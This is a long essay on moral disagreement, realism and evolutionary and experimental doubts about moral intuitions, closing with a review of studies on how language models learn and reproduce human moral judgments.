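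The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubted that these ratings showed what they seemed to. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment*, he noted that the Yasawans had judged theft, poisoning, hitting and taboo-breaking with the same mildness, and suggested that they may have thought the middle of the scale was the proper answer. The story about theft also involved strangers, whom Yasawans rarely meet at home, and earlier research had found that Yasawans consider stealing from a tourist resort more acceptable than stealing from a fellow villager. Barrett replied that differences in how people interpreted the stories might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation. He still thought the data worth collecting, but given this concession, they are weak evidence that the participants disagreed about the same acts.

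Other evidence suggests that the difference is real, though smaller than it looked. In *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, Curtin, Barrett and colleagues describe a later study in which indigenous Fijians again gave more weight to outcomes than to intentions, but still thought it somewhat bad to try to harm someone and fail. They also searched ethnographic records and found that many societies held people responsible for harm whether or not they intended it. Among the Nivkh of Siberia, for example, a clan had to avenge even an accidental killing. A milder example is that Western law sometimes makes a company pay for injuries from a defective product, even if the company was careful.

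Curtin and colleagues reanalyzed data from the ten societies and found that people gave less weight to intentions where kinship ties were stronger. They suggest that considering intentions is most useful to people who have to choose friends and partners from a large pool. Where families already determine most relationships, judging by outcomes may do more to keep the peace. Some Pacific societies also discourage people from speculating about what others are thinking. If Yasawans believe that nobody can know another person's intentions, they disagree with people in Los Angeles about a nonmoral fact.

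Mackie could say that these judgments reflect ways of life, as he expected. Boyd could say that different rules serve the same human needs in different circumstances, so the societies might agree about what matters but differ about how to achieve it. Researchers can't tell from the experiment which explanation is correct. They would need to ask people from both kinds of society which rule would be right in the other society's circumstances.

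### Three trolleys in 42 countries

Trolley cases specify more of the facts in advance. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected 70,000 responses to three trolley cases in ten languages. In the first, a bystander can turn the trolley away from five people and toward one on a side track. In the second, the side track loops back toward the five, so turning the trolley saves them only because the one person's body stops it. In the third, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge.

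In every country, people were most willing to accept the sacrifice in the first case and least willing in the third. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, which reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among farmers in Nicaragua, gives typical acceptance rates of about four-fifths for turning the trolley and half for pushing the man. But approval rates differed a good deal between countries. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 study, approval was significantly lower in Eastern countries than in Western ones, and research in 45 countries found broadly similar results.

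The countries were therefore like thermometers that agree on which of two rooms is warmer but not on either room's temperature. This is more agreement than Mackie's argument might lead us to expect, and it concerns cases that few participants are likely to have studied. Awad and colleagues suggested that the shared order comes from basic features of human thought, but according to the 2025 study, they had no direct evidence for this. Even if they were right, those features could lead people in different countries to make the same mistake.

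The differences in approval may depend partly on how people expect others to judge their answers. Awad and colleagues found that people rejected sacrifices more often in countries where friends and partners are hard to replace. Someone willing to push a man to his death may seem like a dangerous friend, and seeming dangerous is riskier in those countries. If this is the explanation, some participants may have disagreed more about what it is wise to say than about what is right. But within each country, people who had read the same story and faced similar social pressures still disagreed about the footbridge.

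### What philosophers agree about

Philosophers have had more time than most people to consider these cases. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report on the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers 100 questions. About 63 percent said that one should turn the trolley, and 13 percent said that one should not. In the footbridge case, 56 percent were against pushing the man and 22 percent were in favor. The rest were undecided or gave other answers.

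They agreed less about theory. Roughly a third favored consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Roughly another third favored deontology, on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Slightly more favored virtue ethics, which starts from the character of a good person. This pattern gives some support to the comparison with science, because scientists also tend to agree more about observations than about the theories that explain them. The support is limited, because a laboratory would not rely on an instrument that one in five trained observers read the opposite way from most of the others.

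This is also the hardest disagreement for Boyd to trace to nonmoral facts, because the footbridge story stipulates those facts and the philosophers had nothing to gain. He could say the case is too contrived to have an answer, but he could less easily say this about eating meat, which happens every day and on which the philosophers were almost evenly divided. Part of that dispute is about how much animals suffer, but philosophers who agree about the suffering still disagree about how much it matters. There is more agreement on some other practical questions, such as capital punishment, which about three-quarters thought impermissible.

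### Drifting continents and doubtful axioms

Scientists can also disagree for a long time. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had moved, and most geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years. Both sides knew that the coasts of Africa and South America matched and that the two continents had similar fossils, but they disagreed about whether anything could move a continent. In the 1960s, researchers found magnetic patterns in the ocean floor that made sense if the floor was spreading, and most geologists changed their minds within a few years. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, while agreeing about what their instruments will show.

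Some mathematicians disagree about the foundations of their subject. Clarke-Doane mentions Hermann Weyl, who rejected a basic principle of calculus, and Edward Nelson, who denied that every whole number has a successor. The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks this kind of disagreement is much more common in ethics. Clarke-Doane answers that few people disagree about mathematical axioms only because few have any opinion about which ones are true. Those who do disagree have little personal stake in the answer, so self-interest can't explain their disagreement the way it often can in ethics.

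The comparison with mathematics is a good reply to anyone who thinks that expert disagreement shows that a subject has no facts. But mathematicians who disagree about an axiom can still agree about what follows from it, and they can check each other's proofs. Clarke-Doane points out that nearly everyone agrees on some moral claims too, for instance that it is wrong to burn babies for fun. However, he says that in both subjects the claims everybody accepts do little to help us choose between rival theories.

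Ethics, then, seems to differ from science and mathematics only by degree in how much people disagree. It differs more in how disagreements end. Geologists could recognize the magnetic patterns as evidence whichever theory they had started with. People who disagree about the footbridge have no comparable discovery to wait for, because they already know everything that happens in the story. Mathematicians who disagree about axioms are in much the same position.

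### Does realism need agreement?

Realism by itself doesn't predict that people will agree, because a fact can exist without anybody being able to discover it. To predict agreement, we have to add that people can discover the moral facts. The philosopher David Wiggins's version of this idea is roughly that if something is true, people will come to agree about it in favorable circumstances. Most realists want to accept something like this. Russ Shafer-Landau, a realist himself, thinks realism without it would be coherent but have almost no appeal.

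A realist can still hold that people can discover some moral facts without claiming they can discover all of them. She would then expect agreement on some questions and could accept permanent disagreement on others. Kelly and McGrath's objection to reflective equilibrium still applies to anyone who also claims that the method is enough to bring people to the truth.

Disagreement might instead show that we lack moral knowledge, whether or not there are moral facts. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Similarly, if two thermometers disagree and you can't tell which is faulty, you don't know the temperature. Her argument applies to controversial questions such as eating meat, but not to whether pain is bad, which hardly anyone disputes. A 2025 study cited in the Stanford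 Encyclopedia of Philosophy found clear majority views on several of the controversial questions, so her argument may apply to fewer of them than she thought. Philosophers also disagree about moral realism, which 62 percent favored and 26 percent rejected in the PhilPapers survey, so critics of realism who think that expert disagreement rules out knowledge can't claim to know that realism is false.

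Enoch (2009), in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?*, concludes that the arguments that seriously threaten realism don't depend much on disagreement itself. One such argument treats disagreement as a symptom of unreliable methods. Suppose that one employer learned from his family and neighbors to excuse the man who killed over an insult, and another learned in the same way to condemn him. Even if the second employer is right, he could easily have been wrong, because the same method would have given him the opposite view if he had grown up in the first employer's town. The argument would cast doubt even on moral beliefs that everyone shares, if people acquire them in the same way. A realist can reply that the two employers did not really use the same method, perhaps because only one of them had questioned what he was taught. The realist would then have to say which differences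 between methods matter, and show that the better method leads to the truth more often.

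## 2006 onwards: evolutionary and experimental doubts about intuitions

If everybody got their moral beliefs from the same unreliable source, they might agree and all be wrong. Natural selection could be such a source, since all humans share an evolutionary history. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that moral realists can't explain why selection would have led people toward moral truth. Boyd, by contrast, had thought that evolution made moral knowledge easier to explain than scientific knowledge.

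### Lions, bonobos and social insects

Street begins with judgments that people in most times and places accept, such as that we have a reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favors. We can just as easily conceive of someone who thinks that a stranger's child matters more than her own, or that altruistic people deserve punishment, but creatures who lived by such views would have left few descendants. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to protect their young and to help those who have groomed them, which suggests that these tendencies are older than human culture.

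She claims that our ancestors inherited tendencies to feel, without putting it into words, that a situation called for a certain response. These tendencies then influenced the judgments that people made once they could speak and reflect. She doesn't claim that people inherit more complex beliefs, such as the belief that they should return favors, since accepting those probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that they should kill other men's children, and women might not have held it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might have thought our own survival good only when it was useful to the group.

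Street admits that this history is speculative and says only what would follow if it were roughly right. *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism* argues that we don't yet have the evidence to decide whether morality evolved in a way that undermines moral knowledge. This may not help the realist much, because the paper suggests that the uncertainty could itself be a reason for doubt. Similarly, a nurse who learned that half the thermometers in a batch were faulty would have a reason to doubt hers before she knew whether it was one of them.

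### Drifting toward Bermuda

Street asks how the moral truths that realists believe in are related to the natural selection that shaped our judgments. If a realist answers that they are unrelated, relying on our judgments is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might get there, but only by an extraordinary coincidence.

Street answers the objection that people have corrected many of their values through careful thought. She argues that when we reflect on a value judgment, we test it against our other value judgments. If natural selection distorted nearly all of these judgments, checking them against each other won't correct them.

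This resembles Kelly and McGrath's objection to reflective equilibrium, but their example was an imaginary man who believed in random killing, and we can hope our own starting points are better than his. Street gives a reason to doubt that they are. If selection would have led us to favor our own children whatever the moral truth was, our conviction that we should favor them is no better evidence than the testimony of a witness who would have accused Smith whether or not he was guilty.

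The realist could say instead that selection favored people who could recognize moral truths, as it favored cheetahs that could run fast. Street calls this the tracking account and thinks it is poor science. Parents who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, so more of their children survived. This explains why the judgment is common, and adding that it is true doesn't improve the explanation. On her alternative, the adaptive link account, such judgments were useful because of what they got people to do, somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface.

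Some true beliefs help an animal survive, such as the belief that there is a fire in front of it. But most animals would gain nothing from detecting very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and the ability would use energy. So a realist has to explain why detecting moral truths would be more like detecting fires. The tracking account also has trouble with judgments that many of us now reject, such as the judgment that outsiders matter less than members of our own group. Selection could easily have favored that judgment, but a realist who thinks it is false can't say that people make it because it is true.

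*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout from a philosophy course, points out gaps in Street's alternative, the adaptive link account. If all that mattered was that parents fed their children, a strong urge to feed them would have been enough, and it is unclear why people also came to judge that they ought to. Some moral judgments, such as the judgment that something is permissible but not required, don't seem to push us toward any action. These are good reasons to think the account is incomplete, but they don't show that adding moral truth would complete it.

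A realist might suggest that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other ability. Nobody thinks selection favored our ancestors for their skill at astrophysics, yet people can do astrophysics. Street replies that astrophysics grew out of more basic abilities to learn about our surroundings, which were useful because they were fairly accurate. The realist would have to identify a basic ability from which moral knowledge grew in the same way.

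### Are needs the missing link?

The tracking account is especially hard to defend for realists who think moral facts are not natural facts and have no effects. As Street says, a creature can't run into such facts or fall over them. Naturalists can defend the account more easily, because on their view moral facts can affect what happens to people.

Boyd thought people's ability to recognize human needs was no more accidental than their having fairly reliable senses. A parent who couldn't tell whether a baby was hungry or ill would have been less likely to raise it. If goodness consists largely in the satisfaction of needs, then people who noticed needs were noticing part of what goodness is, and the match between selection and moral truth would not be a coincidence.

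David Copp gave a related reply to Street in 2008. He thinks that moral truths depend on which moral code would best serve a society's needs, and that natural selection could have given people moral beliefs that roughly fit such a code.

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, base their version of moral realism on cooperation. People did better if others wanted to work with them, and often the most reliable way to get a reputation for fairness was to be fair. As social life became more complex, people could no longer settle every question about work and property case by case, so they relied on shared expectations, which turned into norms. Some norms support stable cooperation better than others, whatever anybody thinks of them. Sterelny and Fraser identify moral truths with the rules in the better sets of norms, and argue that people evolved partly to recognize these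 truths.

They claim only a partial vindication, because moral thinking also evolved to do other things. Some norms may only coordinate people, like the steps of a dance, or mark who belongs to a group. Norms of disgust and respect for authority have probably influenced morality too. They compare moral belief with traditional astronomy, which guided people's actions well despite being badly wrong about what the stars are.

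This gives a naturalist a way to decide which intuitions to trust more. Someone's sense that a partner has cheated him may come from an ability that evolved to detect threats to cooperation. The disgust of the man at the well more likely comes from norms that separate one group from another, so there is less reason to trust it.

### What the ants would conclude

Street had anticipated the naturalist's reply in 2006. She grants that if goodness is some ordinary natural fact, there could be a good evolutionary explanation of how people came to detect it. But we need to know which natural fact goodness is. Sturgeon and Brink thought we should find out by developing the best moral theory we can, starting from judgments we are confident about, such as that Hitler was depraved. Natural selection has influenced those judgments too, so Street asks again why judgments with this history should lead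 us to the right answer. She finds it even less plausible that our ancestors had more children because they could tell which natural facts are identical with moral ones.

In one thought experiment, intelligent ants take up moral philosophy. They are confident that an ant's life matters only as far as it serves the colony, and after careful reflection they conclude that goodness is whatever helps the colony flourish. They can add that it is no accident that ants are good at recognizing what a colony needs. Their defense of their theory is just as good as Boyd's defense of his. If the ants are wrong and we are right, a realist must explain why evolution led us, and not them, to the moral truth.

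A naturalist could say instead that both are right, because the ants, like the people of Moral Twin Earth, use "good" for a different property. Street doesn't count this as genuine realism, since no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would make one sense of "good" better than the other. She makes the same objection to some other naturalist theories, and she later said that her argument was not aimed at Copp's kind of realism.

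In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson (2021) thinks she is wrong to exclude such views. When a leopard chases an impala, a successful hunt would be good for the leopard and bad for the impala. Neither animal is mistaken, and what will nourish or harm them doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Likewise, two groups could use "good" for different properties and both state facts that are independent of their attitudes. Williamson adds that science also began from a limited point of view and got far beyond it, and he sees nothing in evolution that limits how far morality could do the same.

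Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, agrees that this kind of realism survives Street's argument, but thinks it leaves the practical question open. Someone who knew everything about what is good in our sense and in the ants' sense would still have to decide which of the two to act on. Our intuitions would not help her decide if they were evidence only about what is good in our sense.

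The naturalist reply therefore does remove a coincidence, but only for somebody who already accepts the naturalist's theory of goodness.

### Six chairs and a laptop

Nobody can explain eyesight without relying on what people have seen, so it may seem unfair to forbid realists to use any moral beliefs when they explain moral knowledge. In a passage quoted in *Applications in Metaethics*, Street answers this objection by comparing two defenses of eyesight. In the first, you look around, see six chairs, a laptop and a table, note that evolution gave you the ability to make these judgments, and conclude that the ability must be reliable. The second defense is that animals can run into objects, eat them or get hurt by them, so animals that detected objects accurately tended to survive. Both rely on eyesight, but Street thinks only the second gives us a reason to trust it.

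She puts many realist replies in the first group, including what philosophers call third-factor accounts, in which something that helped our ancestors reproduce also makes a moral judgment true. For example, Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that helping your children spreads your genes through the same feature that makes it right, which is that it benefits them.

*Applications in Metaethics* argues that such accounts are more like the second defense, because they also explain how the judgments became accurate. It then questions whether the second defense is better than the first. Suppose we find a book of unknown origin about a forgotten period of history, and we read in it that careful scholars destroyed all the inaccurate books of this kind. That passage gives us no reason to trust the book. On this view, as in Irikefe's defense of intuition, ethics is no worse off than perception.

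That seems too quick. The evolutionary explanation of eyesight has consequences that could have turned out false. It suggests, for example, that animals living in dark caves should tend to lose their sight over many generations, and many have. Boyd's explanation also has testable consequences, but they concern how well people recognize needs. No similar test shows whether goodness consists in satisfying needs.

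*Darwinian Normative Skepticism* distinguishes two claims a realist might make. The stronger is that selection favored moral tendencies because they were reliable. The weaker is that selection favored certain tendencies that were in fact reliable, just as a sieve that passes only small beads will collect green ones if all the small beads are green, even though it doesn't sort by color. The paper finds problems with both claims and rejects the weaker one in principle. We can check the color of the beads by looking at them, which we can't do for the reliability of moral tendencies.

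Street's own view faces a version of her problem. She thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own value judgments, which would explain why people are often right about their own reasons. But we also judge other people's reasons, and *Applications in Metaethics* objects that her view explains less easily why those judgments would be accurate. It adds that her dilemma doesn't by itself refute realism. Someone could accept that there are moral truths independent of us and conclude that we know very few of them. That conclusion would be just as damaging to the idea that intuitions are evidence.

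The handout recommends judging intuitions separately. Evolution may have pushed us toward the truth about pain but away from the truth about incest, which many people think is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. The recommendation is sensible, but to sort intuitions this way we need some idea of which ones are true.

### 200 saved or 400 dead

Psychologists can look for one kind of error without knowing the moral truth or where an intuition came from. They change something that shouldn't affect the answer and see whether the answer changes. If a thermometer gives a different reading when the nurse switches hands, at least one reading is wrong.

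Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1981. They asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the researchers described the certain option as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when they described it as letting 400 die. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 participants and found an effect about half as large.

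The order in which people read cases can also affect their judgments. People who read the footbridge case first tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly, while reading the bystander case first has much less effect on their view of pushing the man. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked in 2012 whether philosophers were less affected by order. They gave pairs of cases in different orders to more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, as well as to other academics and the general public. The effects of order were about the same size in all three groups.

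The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted by the end, including the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. Both groups had read the same cases by then, so it is hard to defend this effect by saying that the first case taught them something relevant to the second. This is a particular problem for reflective equilibrium, in which people use judgments about cases to choose principles.

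In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This didn't reduce the effects of order or wording. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less affected than the rest. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five biases. Some of the biases affected the experts too, though in some cases slightly less than they affected other people.

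These results are a problem for the comparison with a physicist's hunches, which are supposed to improve with training. Boyd could answer that academic philosophy is the wrong training, because it teaches people to analyze arguments rather than to notice what others need. On his account, nurses or social workers might do better, though researchers would have to test them on cases from ordinary life.

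Wording usually has a smaller effect than the disease experiment might suggest. In 2021 Kelsey McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments in which moral choices were described in terms of gains or losses to almost 50,000 participants in total. The average effect was moderate, but it became small when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. With an effect that small, the average person in one group would give a higher rating than about 59 percent of the other group, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. In a 2016 review, Joanna Demaree-Cotton estimated that framing leaves about 80 percent of moral judgments unchanged.

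Sensitivity to wording limits how reliable moral intuitions can be. Suppose that 20 percent of people would change their answer to a yes-or-no question if it were reworded in a way that makes no moral difference. Each of them is right under one wording and wrong under the other. If the two wordings are equally common, at least 10 percent of all answers are wrong.

But 90 percent is only an upper limit, because the other 80 percent of people, who give the same answer under both wordings, could all be wrong. The man at the well would probably condemn the woman however anyone described what she did. If Street is right, the judgments that selection influenced most, such as that our own children come first, may be among our steadiest, and experiments on wording and order would not reveal it if they were mistaken.

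## Since 2021: what language models have learned from human moral judgments

The influences that make human moral judgments doubtful could also affect those of language models. A model has no children to favor and no ancestors who left more descendants by favoring theirs, but it learns from text by people who do. It could therefore pick up the effects of natural selection from that text, along with the effects of many different upbringings.

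In this research, a model's "moral judgment" means the rating or answer it gives when someone describes a case. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

### Text, ratings and written principles

Human moral opinion enters a model at every stage of its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a large amount of text. People praise, blame and excuse each other in that text, so the model can't predict it well without predicting those judgments. For example, after "he stole from his dying mother, which was", the word "cruel" is a better guess than "thoughtful". The text also contains contradictory moral views, so a model at this stage can continue a slaveholder's sermon as readily as an abolitionist's pamphlet.

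Developers then train the model to give some answers rather than others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The raters' moral opinions and the developer's instructions both affect their choices.

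Raters may also reward answers that only sound right. *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that models trained this way rely heavily on superficial cues. For example, a model may object to a message about shooting immigrants but not to one that suggests donating a boat so they can go home, although both express the same hostility.

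Developers can also write principles down. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and an AI system does some of the rating. The process still depends on people, because they wrote the principles and the model learned what words like "harmful" mean from human text. A developer could even include a principle about method, such as treating moral intuitions as evidence. A model that did so would be following the developer's view of moral knowledge, so its behavior would be no reason to think that view correct.

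### What prediction alone teaches

Researchers can partly separate these influences by comparing models before and after the later stages of training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven such pairs. One model in each pair had learned only to predict text, and the other had also learned to follow instructions. The researchers looked for five kinds of moral concern that some psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

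When a model processes a sentence, it produces long lists of numbers. For each moral concern, such as care, Yu and colleagues averaged these numbers over scenarios about that concern and subtracted the average for other scenarios. The difference is a direction that represents the concern inside the model. They then gave the model Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral concern, and measured how far the model's numbers lay in each direction.

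In all seven models trained only to predict text, posts with a given label tended to score higher than the comparison posts, for all five concerns. The models had therefore learned to distinguish these concerns before any rater judged their answers. In the weakest cases, however, a labeled post outscored a comparison post only a little more than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance, even at the layer that worked best.

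Later training changed these distinctions but did not create them. It made care easier to pick out in one of the Llama models and made all five concerns harder to pick out in one of the Qwen models. The directions also influence what the models output. Yu and colleagues added a direction to a model's internal numbers while it answered a moral questionnaire, and its answers shifted toward that concern. In 68 of 70 tests, the shift was roughly proportional to the amount they added.

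This is good evidence that models do more than repeat memorized sentences about morality. But a model can learn to recognize talk of purity from people like the man at the well, whether or not purity matters morally. The pattern Yu and colleagues found inside the models reflects how people write about right and wrong.

### Delphi's 1.7 million judgments

Delphi, which researchers in Seattle released in 2021, was the first widely discussed attempt to teach a model morality directly. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained an existing language model with 11 billion parameters on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. The judgments came from paid online workers, most of them educated white Americans.

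On examples not seen in training, Delphi gave the same verdict as the workers 92.8 percent of the time. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, agreed with them 79.5 percent of the time. Delphi's verdicts also changed with context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

Delphi reached 86.9 percent after training on only a thousandth of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgments. That is too few to learn so much about everyday morality from scratch, so the underlying model had presumably learned most of what it needed from ordinary text and earlier training in common-sense reasoning.

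Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a large-scale version of Rawls's 1951 proposal to find the patterns in people's moral judgments. But Rawls wanted verdicts from competent judges who had looked into a real dispute and heard all sides. The online workers whose judgments Delphi learned from mostly judged short descriptions, and nobody checked whether they met his other conditions. Delphi is therefore better evidence of what these workers thought than of what Rawls would have counted as their considered judgments.

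Delphi's makers said it described people's judgments and did not prescribe any. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that a system can't hand out moral verdicts without being prescriptive. Someone describing a society's morality should expect conflicting judgments and can report them all, but someone who asks Delphi whether to do something gets one answer.

Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on human rights by giving it about 8,000 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property, which combined 38 rights with 213 groups of people. Delphi rejected 1.3 percent of them, most often when they concerned people who were poor or homeless. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have these rights, it rejected only 0.2 percent. The text a model learns from describes both how people treat the poor and how they think the poor should be treated, and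 the original wording could refer to either.

The researchers then collected more judgments on topics where Delphi had done badly and trained it on them, which reduced the 1.3 percent to 0.7 percent. This improvement also came from people, who had decided which of Delphi's answers were mistakes.

### A correlation of 0.95

In 2023, the general-purpose model GPT-3.5 did better than Delphi, though on a different test. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues took 464 scenarios from five published papers, in which people had rated acts ranging from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from an oncoming car. They showed the model 16 other scenarios as examples, then asked it to rate the 464. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be perfect.

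GPT-3.5's judgments differed from people's in a few cases. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than they did. Dillion and colleagues interpreted the correlation cautiously, suggesting that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because so much depends on obvious features, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. They also noted that a model tends to give one typical opinion, whereas a group of people would give many, so it can stand in for at most a single participant.

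Ratings can also differ despite a high correlation. A thermometer that always reads ten degrees too high correlates perfectly with an accurate one. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlation was again high, but the models' ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

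Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found a more serious problem. They suspected that models did well on Dillion's scenarios because the wording was familiar, so they changed the meaning of 30 of the scenarios by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the original or altered versions on a scale from −4 to 4.

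One of the original scenarios describes a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him," and the altered version says "to shave him." People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. Across the four models, correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.97 to 0.99 for the original scenarios but only from 0.46 to 0.64 for the altered ones.

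On these items GPT-4o-mini resembled the toy thermometer with 37 degrees painted on it. Its ratings changed by 0.42 points on average, compared with 2.20 for people. The other models responded more. Ratings from Centaur, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, changed by 1.25 points. All four models are now well behind the best ones, which may read more carefully. The experiment still shows that a model can match people almost perfectly on a set of moral questions without responding to what makes the acts right or wrong.

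### Matching verdicts, different grounds

Most tests would not detect this. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical competence of language models, and found that the papers mainly tested whether models could match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues argue in *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) that a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new situations. The openly available models whose reasoning they tested had particular trouble working out what an abstract value, such as loyalty, required in a specific case.

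Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared verdicts and reasons directly. They selected 500 items from a published set of ethics questions, and three people judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88 to 89 percent of the items, about as often as the people agreed with one another.

For some items, anyone who judged an act wrong also had to say why by choosing one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing respect. The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of reasons by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in at least one. If one person chooses harm and respect and another chooses harm and honesty, the overlap is one third. On everyday moral questions, the average overlap between a model and a person was 0.35.

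For comparison, the overlap between two people's reasons was only 0.42. People who agree that an act is wrong often disagree about why, so much of the gap between people and models would exist between any two people. The three leading models overlapped more with one another, at 0.69. Whatever makes their reasons differ from ours seems to affect them all in similar ways, so one model may be less useful for checking another.

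The study had only five annotators, so a different five might have given different reasons. The principles a model selects also may not have influenced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues point out. People's stated reasons can mislead in the same way.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a single story about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. In different versions, the physician keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two groups, of 125 and 742 people, had already rated the physician's character and motives on six-point scales. Wu and Dreher put the same questions to five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

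People in the smaller group rated the physician's character 1.23 points higher if the physician reported the fraud, and every model's rating also rose, by 0.62 to 2.61 points. But people and models differed about the physician's motives. People did not think that a physician who reported the fraud cared more about helping others, and they suspected somewhat more of a wish to harm a colleague (0.66 points). All five models rated the physician who reported it as more helpful, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, and their hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently.

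A motive is a nonmoral fact, so people and models gave similar moral verdicts while disagreeing about the facts. Philosophers who disagree about the footbridge case, by contrast, agree on the facts and differ in their verdicts. The physician is fictional, but researchers could study the motives of real whistleblowers to find out whether people are too suspicious of them or models judge them too favorably.

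### Families, omissions and the word "no"

Models also differ from people in what changes their judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers then changed some of the stories by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of your family.

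All three changes made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on average, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to suffering and family. In a survey of 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas, making the victims family members had the largest effect, increasing willingness to break the rule by about 12 points, compared with about 10 for vivid suffering and about 8 for explicit benefits. These differences are small for a survey of this size, so the order might change in a larger one.

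Models that agreed with people more often about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond more like them when the dilemmas changed. GPT-4o-mini matched people's verdicts in 65 percent of the original dilemmas, while OpenHermes, an older model, matched them in only 35 percent. But when the suffering or benefits in a dilemma changed, OpenHermes's judgments shifted more like people's than GPT-4o-mini's did.

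Some models also exaggerate a human tendency. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans responded to 22 dilemmas. When a person's own interests conflicted with the greater good, the models recommended more altruism than people did. In other dilemmas, a person could break a moral rule to get a better result. People often prefer to do nothing in such cases, which psychologists call omission bias, and the models preferred inaction more strongly.

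A preference for inaction isn't always a mistake. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than letting die will often recommend doing nothing, as most of us do about Room 306. But in a second experiment, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, and no moral theory could defend that. For example, a model might say no when asked whether you should report a friend's crime, and also say no when asked whether you should keep quiet about it. At least one of those answers must be wrong. People did not show this bias.

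Cheung and colleagues found both biases again when they used everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people showed neither bias in those cases, so the models can't simply have been exaggerating what people do. The researchers compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and concluded that this training was the likely source of the biases.

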